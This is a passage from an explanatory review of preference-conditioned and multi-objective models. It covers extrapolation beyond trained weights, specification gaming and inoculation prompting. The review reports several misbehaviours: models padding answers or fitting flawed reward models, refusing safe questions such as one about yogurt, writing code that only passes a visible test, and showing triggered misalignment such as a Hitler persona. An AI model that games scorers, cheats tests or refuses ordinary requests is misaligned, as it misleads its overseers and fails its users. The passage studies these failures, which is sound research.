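Suppose the chatbot that can refuse, answer in full or answer with care trains only on harmlessness weights between 0.4 and 0.6, where careful answers are best. A user then sets the weight to 0.8. The correct response is now to refuse, which scores 0.8. The chatbot might instead level off and keep giving careful answers, which score 0.6. Its performance might collapse, perhaps into garbled text that scores zero on both objectives. Or its behaviour might reverse, so that it answers in full and scores 0.2.

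Such a narrow range gives the chatbot no reason to learn anything but careful answers, so its behaviour is likely to level off at higher weights. Levelling off can also be correct. If training had covered weights up to 0.7, the chatbot would have had a reason to learn to refuse, and levelling off there would be right because refusing stays best up to a weight of 1.

Outside the trained range, it is easier to catch a score that reverses than one that wrongly levels off. A perfect model's score on an objective never falls when that objective's weight rises, even at untrained weights, so a clear fall is a sign of failure, whereas a flat stretch may be correct.

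Lee and colleagues point out that at weights of exactly 100/0, the objective with zero weight can sometimes improve without making the other worse, but the weighted sum doesn't reward the improvement. Suppose a blunt refusal scores (1, 0) and a refusal that suggests a safer alternative scores (1, 0.3). At 100/0 both earn 1, so training doesn't favor the better one. At 99/1 the better refusal earns 0.993 and the blunt one 0.99. If a model is needlessly unhelpful at 100/0, an evaluator should also try 99/1 before concluding that it misreads its weights.

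### Requests beyond the data

Return-conditioned policies, which receive a target score instead of weights, offer the clearest evidence of why performance collapses in some networks and levels off in others. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared Decision Transformer with RvS, both of which learn by copying recorded actions. RvS is a plain feed-forward network that takes the robot's current state and the average reward it should earn per remaining step.

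The researchers trained RvS and Decision Transformer on recorded runs of a simulated walking robot, then requested higher and higher total rewards. On a dataset made up mostly of poor runs, RvS's performance fell quickly once the request passed a certain point, but it held up on two datasets with better runs. Decision Transformer stayed stable on all three.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was stable because it could ignore its target. It receives the target and the state as separate tokens, so its attention layers can disregard an unfamiliar target and still predict a sensible action from the state. To test this, the researchers combined the two into a single token at each step. The modified network followed its targets closely, but its performance deteriorated quickly when the targets went beyond the data.

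This is good evidence that the separate token matters, but it doesn't prove the explanation, because a network can learn to ignore a joined input too. The researchers also didn't block attention to the target in the original network to see whether its behaviour stayed the same.

The table gives scores for some of their main tests, in which they always requested an expert's total. On this scale a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The last column shows scores for RvS with the researchers' remedy added.

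| Robot and data | RvS | Decision Transformer | RvS with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, mostly poor runs | 54.0 | 53.4 | 72.8 |
| Hopper, mixed practice runs | 87.7 | 56.4 | 87.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium runs | 16.2 | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed practice runs | −0.4 | 34.5 | 40.4 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.6 | 66.7 | 76.5 |

RvS did no better than a random policy on one dataset but easily beat Decision Transformer on another, so its design doesn't always fail. The original RvS results were better, but they used a requested total tuned separately for each task.

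### Teaching a network to level off

The remedy has two parts. The first is to train on high-scoring runs more often. This improved RvS's results for high requests, but performance still dropped soon after requests exceeded the best total in the data.

The second part, a conservative regularizer, deals with that drop. It takes runs from the top 5% of the data, raises their target totals to at least the best total on record, and trains the network to choose the original actions anyway. The full training loss is

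ordinary copying loss + α × average of (recorded action − action predicted for the raised target)²

where α sets the strength of the added term and was 1 in the experiments. Suppose the best recorded run totals 3,000 and another good run totals 2,900. Training adds at least 100 to the second run's target, so the network learns that a request for 3,000 or slightly more calls for the actions of a run that earned 2,900. It learns to level off near the best behaviour it has seen. The added amount has an upper limit, so much larger requests remain untrained.

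A simpler fix would be to cap requests at the best total in the data, but for RvS, no single cap worked best on every dataset. The best request was 80% of the highest recorded total on one walking dataset and 100% on two others. Nguyen and colleagues also object that a fixed cap prevents a network from exceeding its data, while their regularizer only discourages it from doing so.

### When ignoring a request is safer

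If a robot can't earn the requested total reward, repeating its best known behaviour is much better than falling over. But the user may never learn that the request failed, because a network that levels off behaves competently whether it met the request or ignored it. A collapse does more damage, but the user is more likely to notice it.

Levelling off is harder to defend for weights than for target scores, which can be impossible to reach. For any weighting, some achievable behaviour has the highest weighted sum or comes arbitrarily close to it. A chatbot that treats 100/0 as if it were 80/20 may therefore fail at something it could have learned to do.

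Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, built D4MORL, a set of recorded robot runs, and left out weightings they considered physically unachievable. Their example is a hopping robot with all the weight on running and none on jumping, since the robot can't run without leaving the floor. But that weighting still has a best behaviour, which is to run as well as possible and jump as much as running requires.

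Ordinary weights can also produce impossible targets. Zhu and colleagues' policies receive both weights and target scores. The obvious targets, the maximum on every objective, would be unlike anything in the network's training even at 50/50, because no recorded run reaches all of them when the objectives conflict. Zhu and colleagues instead estimate which scores suit each weighting and use those as targets. The formula in Rewards-in-Context could also produce impossible targets at 50/50.

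### Weights missing from recorded runs

In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested missing weights by removing runs from D4MORL. Their "Shattered" datasets have gaps in the middle of the weight range, to test interpolation, and their "Narrow" datasets lack both ends, to test extrapolation.

MODULI uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually removes it to produce a plan, here a sequence of future robot states. On its own, the model tended to level off at missing weights by producing plans close to those for the nearest trained weights. The researchers therefore trained an extra network, the slider, to predict how plans change as the weights change. At each step of noise removal, the program combines

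output at the nearest trained weights + (change in weights × slider's output)

For example, if training stopped at 80/20 and the user requests 90/10, the program starts from the 80/20 plan and changes it further in the direction that plans were already changing.

The table compares MODULI with MORvS, Zhu and colleagues' multi-objective version of RvS. For missing weights, it shows the average squared distance between each method's scores and the best scores a separate network predicted, so lower is better. The robots' scores are on different scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

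| Robot | Gaps: MORvS | Gaps: MODULI | Ends missing: MORvS | Ends missing: MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 160 | 140 | 370 | 250 |
| Halfcheetah | 100 | 70 | 290 | 170 |
| Hopper | 1,100 | 220 | 1,370 | 2,420 |
| Swimmer | 16 | 6 | 39 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 650 | 150 | 1,450 | 280 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1,600 | 1,280 | 2,240 | 2,380 |

Both methods had larger errors on every robot when the ends were missing than with gaps, which suggests that extrapolation is harder than interpolation. MODULI had smaller errors than MORvS in all six tests with gaps, but larger errors on both hopper tasks when the ends were missing. On the two-objective hopper, MODULI's error was eleven times as large as with gaps. Its hypervolume on that Narrow dataset was nevertheless higher than MORvS's (2.04 versus 1.98, in tens of millions), so the problem would not be visible from hypervolume alone.

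These results come from three training runs per method, and the reference scores are predictions that could be wrong. The slider helped in most of the nine Narrow tasks where the researchers tested MODULI with and without it, but they describe the extension beyond the data as slight. A simpler method that only copied recorded actions got very low scores at weights missing from the data, and those scores didn't match the request.

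The multi-objective Decision Transformer had larger errors than MORvS in nine of the twelve comparisons and tied in one. It may simply have been a weaker model, but a design that copes well with impossible targets is not always good at following weights missing from training.

### Training can create gaps by accident

Some objective weights can go untrained even when the agent is given the full range during training. Many agents learn from stored experience, where each step is labelled with the weights the agent was given at the time. Some training programs use hindsight relabelling, which replaces that label with the trade-off the agent actually achieved. This is meant to make failed attempts useful, but it also changes which weights the network trains on.

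If a hopping robot falls over within seconds whatever its weights, and each brief attempt earns almost all its reward on one objective, relabelling assigns nearly the same extreme weights to every attempt. Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling in 36 combinations of algorithm and task. It harmed performance in 19 and improved it in one. In the harmed cases, agents fell below 90% of the normal weighted score at an average of 69% of weightings. In three of the four badly harmed cases they examined closely, performance held up near the achieved trade-off and dropped steeply elsewhere.

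The remedy mixes the two labels, with 75% from the requested weights and 25% from the achieved trade-off. If the program requested 50/50 and the robot achieved 90/10, the new label is 60/40. This cut the share of weightings that were abandoned from 69% to 6%. In one hopper task, relabelling half of the steps did no measurable harm, relabelling three quarters did some, and relabelling all of them caused a collapse. Keeping even a minority of the original labels may therefore prevent most of the damage.

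### Safety targets missed in both directions

Mismatches matter more when the target is a safety limit. A constrained Decision Transformer receives one target for total reward and another for total safety cost, such as a penalty for entering a forbidden area. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi et al., 2025) found that actual costs could be well above or well below the target, sometimes for the same policy at different settings.

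They then tested nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 20. In the usual set-up, the cost target equals the limit and the reward target equals the highest reward in the data. They compared this with targets adjusted through trial runs. The table shows costs as multiples of the limit, so a value above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Task | Cost: usual targets | Cost: adjusted targets | Reward: usual targets | Reward: adjusted targets |
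|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 2.23 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Drone-Circle | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With the usual targets, the policy exceeded the cost limit on two of the nine tasks. It stayed below the limit on the other seven, but a low cost doesn't always mean less reward. On Walker2d-Velocity, its cost was only 1% of the limit, and it still earned as much reward as the adjusted version. On Hopper-Velocity, staying below the limit may have reduced its reward somewhat.

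The usual targets, the highest reward and a cost of 20, may be part of the problem. If no recorded run achieved both, the policy was given a combination that was absent from its training data.

Wachi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between target and actual results is mostly a smooth random error that shrinks as the data grow, plus a small bias. One assumption is that the data cover the target, so the theorem does not apply to requests outside the data.

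Because the error is smooth, a few measurements can help predict it. The adjustment method starts from a pair of targets known to be safe, runs the policy, and fits a curve relating targets to results, with an estimate of the curve's uncertainty. It tries only targets whose predicted cost, with a margin for error, stays below the limit. This kept average costs within the limit on all nine tasks, although the researchers warn that a few unsafe trials may still occur. A developer could calibrate a weight dial similarly by measuring what each setting does and relabelling the dial to match.

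*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called *Doctor*. At each step, it generates candidate actions for several targets close to the requested one, predicts the total each would lead to, and takes the action whose prediction is closest to the request. This works only if some candidate comes close and the predictions are accurate. The system could also reduce hidden failures by warning the user when even the closest prediction is far from the request.

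### An objective the model never trained on

Lee and colleagues tested a new objective by changing only the text in front of the prompt. They gave a MAESTRO model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness weights for humor and helpfulness instead, and also tried the reverse. The transferred models traced most of a Pareto front, and their results spanned four to five times the range of the untuned base model given the same prompts. They conclude that MAESTRO learns to follow a stated preference and doesn't just memorize a response to particular objectives.

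That may be right, but both pairs include helpfulness. The humor scorer gives higher scores to brief, casual replies, and the helpfulness scorer to thorough ones, so a model that responded only to its helpfulness weight could move along much of the front. As that weight fell, its replies would get shorter and its humor score would tend to rise, even if it had learned nothing about humor. A stronger test would take a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and give it two new objectives, such as a summary's quality and faithfulness.

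The prompt also describes each objective in words. When Lee and colleagues trained a version without these descriptions, it covered less of the range at the extremes, even for objectives it had trained on. The descriptions probably matter even more for a new objective. Putting weights in the prompt at least makes transfer to a new objective possible, whereas LambdaMix would need a new adapter before a user could give humor any weight.

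### A guarantee based on distance

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that has a guarantee for untrained weights. The agent first learns a separate best policy for each of several weightings. For each policy, it also stores successor features, which predict how much of each objective the policy will collect after a given action. Multiplying these predictions by new weights and adding the results gives the policy's value at those weights, with no further training.

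When the user supplies new weights, the agent evaluates every available action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. This is called generalized policy improvement. Compared with the best possible policy for the new weights, the agent loses at most

2 ÷ (1 − γ) × (φ × d + ε)

where d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest trained ones, φ is the greatest length of the list of scores from a single step, and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

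Suppose γ = 0.9, φ = 1 and the value estimates are exact. If the nearest trained weights are 80/20 and the user requests 100/0, the distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, and the agent loses at most 5.7. This is a weak guarantee because the highest possible total is 10. Adding a policy trained at 95/5 reduces the distance to 0.07 and the maximum loss to 1.4. An error of 0.05 in the value estimates would add 1 to either maximum loss.

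For a single decision, the reasoning is short. Let v′ be the scores of the best behaviour at trained weights w′, and v the scores of the best behaviour at new weights w. Keeping the old behaviour loses

w · (v − v′) = w′ · (v − v′) + (w − w′) · (v − v′)

The first term on the right can't be positive, because v′ was best at w′. The second can't exceed the distance between the weights multiplied by the distance between the scores, so the loss from levelling off is small when w is close to the trained weighting w′. If the chatbot has learned to give careful answers at 50/50 and keeps giving them at 80/20, it loses 0.2, well within the bound of 0.85.

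An ordinary conditioned network has no such guarantee because it doesn't store separate policies to fall back on. It computes its behaviour anew for each set of weights, so its output at 100/0 may be worse than its output at 80/20. The bound allows performance to level off but rules out the kind of collapse that RvS showed with target scores just beyond the trained range.

A developer can recover some of this protection by running the network at the requested weighting and at several trained ones, then using the result with the highest weighted sum at the requested weights. But this comparison is only as reliable as its value estimates. GPI-PD, one of the algorithms Bonin and colleagues tested, chooses its actions by comparing values across stored weightings in this way. Relabelling still lowered its score on one task by four standard deviations, the largest loss in their study.

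## Can a model raise the weighted score without serving the intended objectives?

A model can raise the weighted score without serving the intended objectives because each scorer only approximates its objective. The model can follow its weights perfectly, as measured by the training scorers, while its answers get worse for users. Researchers call this specification gaming. Any trained model can do it, but a preference-conditioned model has a different combined score to exploit at every weighting, and extreme weights remove the objectives that might have penalized the exploit.

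### A different exploit at every weighting

For example, a helpfulness scorer that gives longer answers higher marks might be paired with a scorer for concision. The invented figures below compare a short answer with the same answer padded by repetition.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Actual helpfulness | Concision score | Sum, helpfulness weight 0.5 | Sum, helpfulness weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
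| Short | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Padded | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

At equal weights, the short answer scores higher overall because padding lowers the concision score more than it raises the helpfulness score. The padded answer scores higher overall when helpfulness has more than 75% of the weight.

A sweep of the weights would make this model look well controlled, because its helpfulness score rises from 0.7 to 0.9 with no reversals. Its actual helpfulness falls from 0.7 to 0.6. A model that ignored its weights and always gave the short answer would serve users better, yet a test with the same scorer would show a shortfall of 0.2 at full helpfulness weight. This fault is harder to spot than the one in Snake, where the measured score for eating the remains fell as its weight rose.

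A second objective helps only if it penalizes the exploit. If we replace concision with a harmlessness scorer that gives both answers the same mark, padding raises the weighted score at any positive weight on helpfulness. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model still limits padding somewhat. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1 and an original model that gives the two answers equal probability, the ideal model pads 73% of the time at equal weights and 88% when all the weight is on helpfulness. With concision as the second objective, the figures are 12% and 88%.

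Lee and colleagues found an exploit of this kind in models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, the models refused safe questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness scorer used in training rewarded these refusals, while a different harmlessness scorer penalized them. The problem affected every method in the comparison, including MAESTRO. An ordinary answer about yogurt is as harmless as a refusal, so an accurate scorer would score the two equally, and even a small weight on helpfulness would favour answering.

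### How Rewards-in-Context learns from scores

A model can also fit itself to a flawed scorer by imitation. Rewards-in-Context, which converts a user's weights into target scores, trains its model like this:

1. Reward models score every answer in an existing dataset on each objective. The program rescales each objective's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. It adds the scores to the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, with a marker for each objective.
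3. The model learns to reproduce each answer from the prompt and its scores. The program keeps poor answers too, so the model also learns what low scores look like.
4. The model answers 20,000 training prompts with ambitious targets: the maximum on every objective except one, and a random value on that one.
5. The reward models score the new answers. The program discards any answer that misses the threshold on every objective, with each threshold set at, for example, the 70th percentile. It trains the model on the remaining answers and on original data filtered in the same way, and can then repeat steps 4 and 5.

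Yang and colleagues added steps 4 and 5 because few answers in the original data scored near the Pareto front. Training with two rounds of these steps took 153 hours of processor time, compared with 1,477 hours for five separate models trained by reinforcement learning. Their method also achieved better trade-offs than those models, but the researchers used the same reward models for training and testing.

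A target of 2.0 for helpfulness means the kind of answer that this scorer rates 2.0. If the scorer favours length, long answers get high labels and the model learns to write them when given a high target. Later rounds can make this worse, because the model aims for the highest scores and the same scorers are then used to choose which of its answers to keep.

### Scoring the same answers again

Lee and colleagues tested for this by rescoring the answers each method had already produced for harmlessness and helpfulness, using reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context scored well below the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Both results held on the Anthropic conversations and on BeaverTails.

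The change in ranking must come from the difference between scorers, not from chance in sampling, because the answers stayed the same. Lee and colleagues conclude that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the particular reward models rather than the objectives behind them. They attribute this to its training, which directly teaches the model to reproduce the scorers' behaviour.

That reading is reasonable, but "collapse" is too strong a word for the evidence. Under the original scorers, Rewards-in-Context already had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails, at 6.6 compared with 7.7 to 10.6 for the other methods, though its average weighted score of 0.83 was higher than Panacea's 0.77. Some of the later gap may therefore reflect answers that were already weaker, which the original scores only partly showed. Lee and colleagues present the new results only as curves, so it is hard to tell how much the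 gap grew.

The new scorers may also have flaws. Each objective had only one, and either scorer could favour a style that reinforcement learning produces. The yogurt refusals complicate the results on the Anthropic conversations, where every method got worse on both objectives when harmlessness was weighted heavily. Lee and colleagues therefore treat BeaverTails, where refusing is usually correct, as the cleaner test.

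Reinforcement learning maximizes the scorer's output directly, so it is also unclear why imitation should fit the scorer's flaws more closely. The drift penalty may have limited this in the other methods. One test would be to apply the new scorers to a version of Rewards-in-Context that stops after step 3. If that version did better than the full one, the rounds of generating and selecting answers would be the likely cause. Human ratings of the same answers would help show whether the new scorers were right.

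### When a high score was only luck

Learning from high-scoring examples can teach a model bad decisions even when the scores are accurate. Return-conditioned policies learn which actions came before each total reward in recorded runs. If chance affects the outcome, some of the highest totals come from bad decisions and good luck.

In a hypothetical game with one decision, the safe action always scores 5, and the gamble scores 10 one time in five and nothing otherwise, so it averages 2. The training data contain 1,000 runs, half with each action. About 100 runs score 10, and all of those are gambles. A policy that has learned from these runs will always gamble when a user requests 10, so it will score 2 on average, when a request for 5 would have scored 5.

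The policy has learned its training task correctly. It chooses each action with probability

P(action | total) = P(action) × P(total | action) ÷ P(total)

where the probabilities on the right come from the recorded runs. This gives the probability that an action came before a certain total, which is different from the probability that the action will produce it.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that a modest request doesn't always avoid the problem. In their example, one action always pays 1 and two gambles lose money on average, and the data contain equal numbers of all three. A third of the runs that end with exactly 1 come from a gamble that averages −2.5. A policy asked for 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages

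(1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) = −0.17

More data of the same kind won't fix this, because the proportions stay the same. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

Paster and colleagues prove that, assuming unlimited data and a policy that matches the data perfectly, the policy can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that a run hit the target gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. In the two-action game, a total of 10 means the gamble succeeded, so the condition fails. Many standard tests for these policies, including Atari games and simulated robots, involve little or no chance, which helps explain how Decision Transformer could match its targets so well on Pong and still have this flaw.

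Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the total from each run with an average over similar runs. One network sorts the runs into groups that show which actions the player tended to take but don't help a second network predict the environment's response. ESPER then trains the policy on each group's average total. In the two-action game, a lucky gamble would be labeled 2 instead of 10, and the safe action would have the highest label.

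On the three-action game, Decision Transformer's best average score was −0.02, while ESPER reached the maximum of 1. On 2048, where the only reward is 1 for making a 128 tile, Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and ESPER scored 0.81. ESPER also scored 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent with a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column. The paper lists Decision Transformer's score on that game as 0.8 in the results table but at most 0.2 in the text. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

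Ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum avoids this problem because it compares average rewards, so the gamble counts as 2. Rewards-in-Context mostly avoids it too, since a fixed reward model always gives the same answer the same score. But the reward model's errors can have a similar effect. The highest-scoring answers will include some that scored well by mistake, and training on them teaches the model to repeat whatever caused the mistake. Unlike a lucky gamble, these answers will keep scoring well with the same reward model, so repeated tests won't reveal the mistake unless the reward model changes.

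### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a model learns to pad its answers when told to be 100% helpful, it may also start padding at 50/50. Experiments on inoculation prompting, which uses ordinary instructions, offer some evidence about whether this happens. Researchers train a model on examples of bad behaviour with an added instruction that asks for it, then test the model without the instruction.

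In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that cheated by returning the exact output a visible test expected. For some versions, the training prompts included one of four instructions to write code that worked only on that test. When tested without the instruction, these versions cheated less and solved more problems than a version trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was a cheat. The researchers think the examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much worse.

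The method also reduced agreement with users' wrong answers in maths, reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, and toxicity in replies to Reddit posts. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. For example, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of why inoculation works:

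change without the instruction = k × (level training rewards − level the instruction already produces)

Here k is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose training rewards cheating every time, and the instruction alone already makes the model cheat 80% of the time. Training can then raise the cheating rate by only 20 percentage points, all of which carry over if k is 1. If the model instead trained without the instruction and started at 5%, its cheating rate would rise by 95 points.

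In tests on writing traits such as playfulness and brevity, k was usually close to 1. On this account, inoculation works because the instruction leaves the model less bad behaviour to learn. The behaviour it does learn isn't confined to prompts with the instruction, but carries over to prompts without it. The results on Qwen 2 fit this account less well, because none of the instructions made that model cheat before training. In that case, the formula predicts no benefit unless k is below 1, so some of the cheating probably did stay tied to the instruction.

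Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same idea in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction and asked about other subjects, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. It had largely limited the Spanish, but not the capitals, to prompts containing the instruction.

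They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour causes it to misbehave in many other ways. For example, models trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous advice or expressing hostility to humans. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour. But the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, perhaps because it described general malice rather than faulty code. A user who removes the training condition may therefore remove an exploit's wider effects but not the exploit itself.

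Wichers and colleagues also mention Azarbal and colleagues' version for reinforcement learning, called recontextualization, which uses different prompts for generating answers and for training on them. Applying this to weights could mean having a model write an answer at 50/50 and then training it to give that answer at 100/0. The model might learn fewer exploits, but it would also learn to treat the two weightings alike.

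### Bad behaviour under similar instructions

Even if a model behaves well without the training instruction, cues other than that exact instruction can bring the bad behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When the researchers requested that format and asked the model its name, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

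They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven of the ten models inoculated this way gave that name at most 1% of the time when tested without the instruction. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%, much higher than without inoculation. The models also gave the name in a substantial share of answers when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Telling them to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models, but others then gave the name 90% of the time. A different training instruction worked better, and the behaviour returned only when the test instruction had very similar wording.

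These models learned the Hitler persona from answers they hadn't written. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own answers, so Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on obviously wrong trivia answers that the models had produced under the training instruction. When asked open-ended questions unrelated to trivia, with the instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Instructions with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. The improvement also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B, so it may not be reliable.

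Tests can also miss bad behaviour when it makes up only part of the training data. GPT-4o trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when an instruction told it to format its answers like code. Similarly, a conditioned model that rarely trains at extreme weights could have an exploit that appears at 100/0 but not in tests at 50/50.

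None of these experiments used objective weights, so they are only indirect evidence about conditioned models. It seems plausible that an exploit learned at one weighting would spill over to others when the weights are in the prompt, because "Be 100% helpful, 0% harmless" and "Be 60% helpful, 40% harmless" differ only in their numbers. But a conditioned model also trains at 60/40, where the second objective may penalize an exploit learned at 100/0. The inoculated models had no comparable training to behave well under similar instructions. Spillover is therefore most likely at weights that training rarely samples, or when none of the scorers penalizes the exploit.

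## Do language models follow weights given as ordinary instructions?

Most people who tell a chatbot how much each aim matters are using a model that was never trained on objective weights. It learned to follow instructions in general, but it was never rewarded for behaving differently at 80/20 than at 20/80. In tests, such models usually shift their behavior in the requested direction but get the amount or the balance wrong. In Lee and colleagues' transfer test, for example, an untuned model with weights in its prompt covered only a fifth to a quarter of the range that the trained models covered.

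### Too little change, and changes nobody asked for

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts, for example to make a passage slightly more formal and much shorter. They used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The original text, the request and the rewrite are then three points in the same space, and the steering error is the distance from the rewrite to the request.

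Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.3 for formality. A user wants to raise its difficulty to 0.7 and keep its formality the same, but the rewrite scores 0.6 and 0.7. The three measures are

steering error = √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41

miscalibration = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25

side effects = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

Miscalibration is the shortfall or overshoot in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The side-effect score is the movement at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the total movement. The total movement here is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

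These requests specify amounts of change, so they are closer to target scores than to weights. But the side-effect score also rises when a model makes two requested changes in the wrong proportion. If the user asks for 0.4 more difficulty and 0.2 more formality, and both rise by 0.3, the score is 0.32 even though nothing else changed.

Chang and colleagues tested sixteen models, all released by spring 2025, on 2,048 requests. Each request involved three of the four properties, with "slightly" marking small changes and "much" marking large ones. Median steering error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.770 for choosing the results at random. Larger models judged amounts better, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved with size. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side-effect score,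 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved about as far away from the requested direction as along it.

Some properties also tended to change together. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B often made it more formal too. Its error was 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions. The other model families showed the same pattern, so users had the least control when their priorities went against a model's tendencies.

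### What prompting and training improved

Better prompts mainly helped the model make changes of the requested size. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding specific editing advice and removing the instruction to leave everything else unchanged cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed high. Stating the requested amounts on a scale from 1 to 10 helped only slightly.

Choosing the best of four rewrites from Llama 3.1 8B gave a median error of 0.404, lower than any model achieved with a single rewrite. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites but rarely did. Finding them took a lot of sampling, because each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

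Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the same model to change either difficulty or formality. The table shows average scores on 1,024 requests about new texts.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 answers | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
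| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error cut miscalibration by 70% but slightly increased side effects. The untrained model's side effects look better than they should because it returned the text unchanged 13% of the time, and an unchanged text has no side effects and a miscalibration of 1.

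The researchers also report that the trained model got better at controlling the two properties independently. Before training, side effects were 0.114 higher for requests in opposite directions than for requests in the same direction. After training, the gap was 0.005. But the gap shrank mostly because side effects on same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. On opposite-direction requests, they fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

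The trained model also sometimes satisfied the formulas in odd ways. When asked to make one text less formal, it wrote that someone was "totally getting roasted" and added so many filler words that the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. The formality formula counts parts of speech, so extra adverbs and interjections lower the score. The longer sentences also caused an unrequested rise in the text's reading level, from grade 9.9 to 12.6.

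### Numerical weights in the prompt

In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave untuned models a prompt with weights for helpfulness and humor, shifted the weight from one to the other in steps of 0.2, and scored the answers with a reward model for each objective. For comparison, they trained Qwen3-8B using three methods, including Rewards-in-Context and training a separate model for each weighting.

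The prompted models generally scored higher than the trained models, but their results were poorly spread along the front, while the trained models' results formed smooth, well-spaced fronts. A user would get good answers from the prompted models but have little control over the balance between objectives. The separately trained models spread out at the same weights, so the task does offer a trade-off, but it may be milder among the better answers that the prompted models gave.

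Luo and colleagues suggest that a single prompt merges all the preferences into one signal, which makes their relative importance hard to recover. Their own method, MATO, keeps the objectives separate while the model writes, with no training:

1. Before each token, the model makes one prediction per objective, with only that objective described in its prompt.
2. The program adjusts the user's weights in favour of whichever objective the answer has served least so far.
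3. It raises each predicted probability to the power of the objective's adjusted weight and multiplies the results together. It also multiplies in the prediction from a prompt that contains every objective and the user's original weights.
4. It strengthens the combined signal through 80 small updates and then draws the token.

MATO's front was much better than those of the other untrained methods. But the second step changes what the weights mean, because the program multiplies each weight by exp(−score so far) for that objective and rescales the results to sum to one. If the user asks for 80/20 and the first objective's score is 2 points ahead, the weights become 35/65. MATO therefore partly favors balanced progress across the objectives, which a weighted sum doesn't reward.

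The explanation about merged preferences is also untested. Luo and colleagues removed parts of MATO to see what each contributed, but they measured answer quality at equal weights, not how well the balance could be controlled. MATO takes 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a trained specialist.

### Priorities described in words

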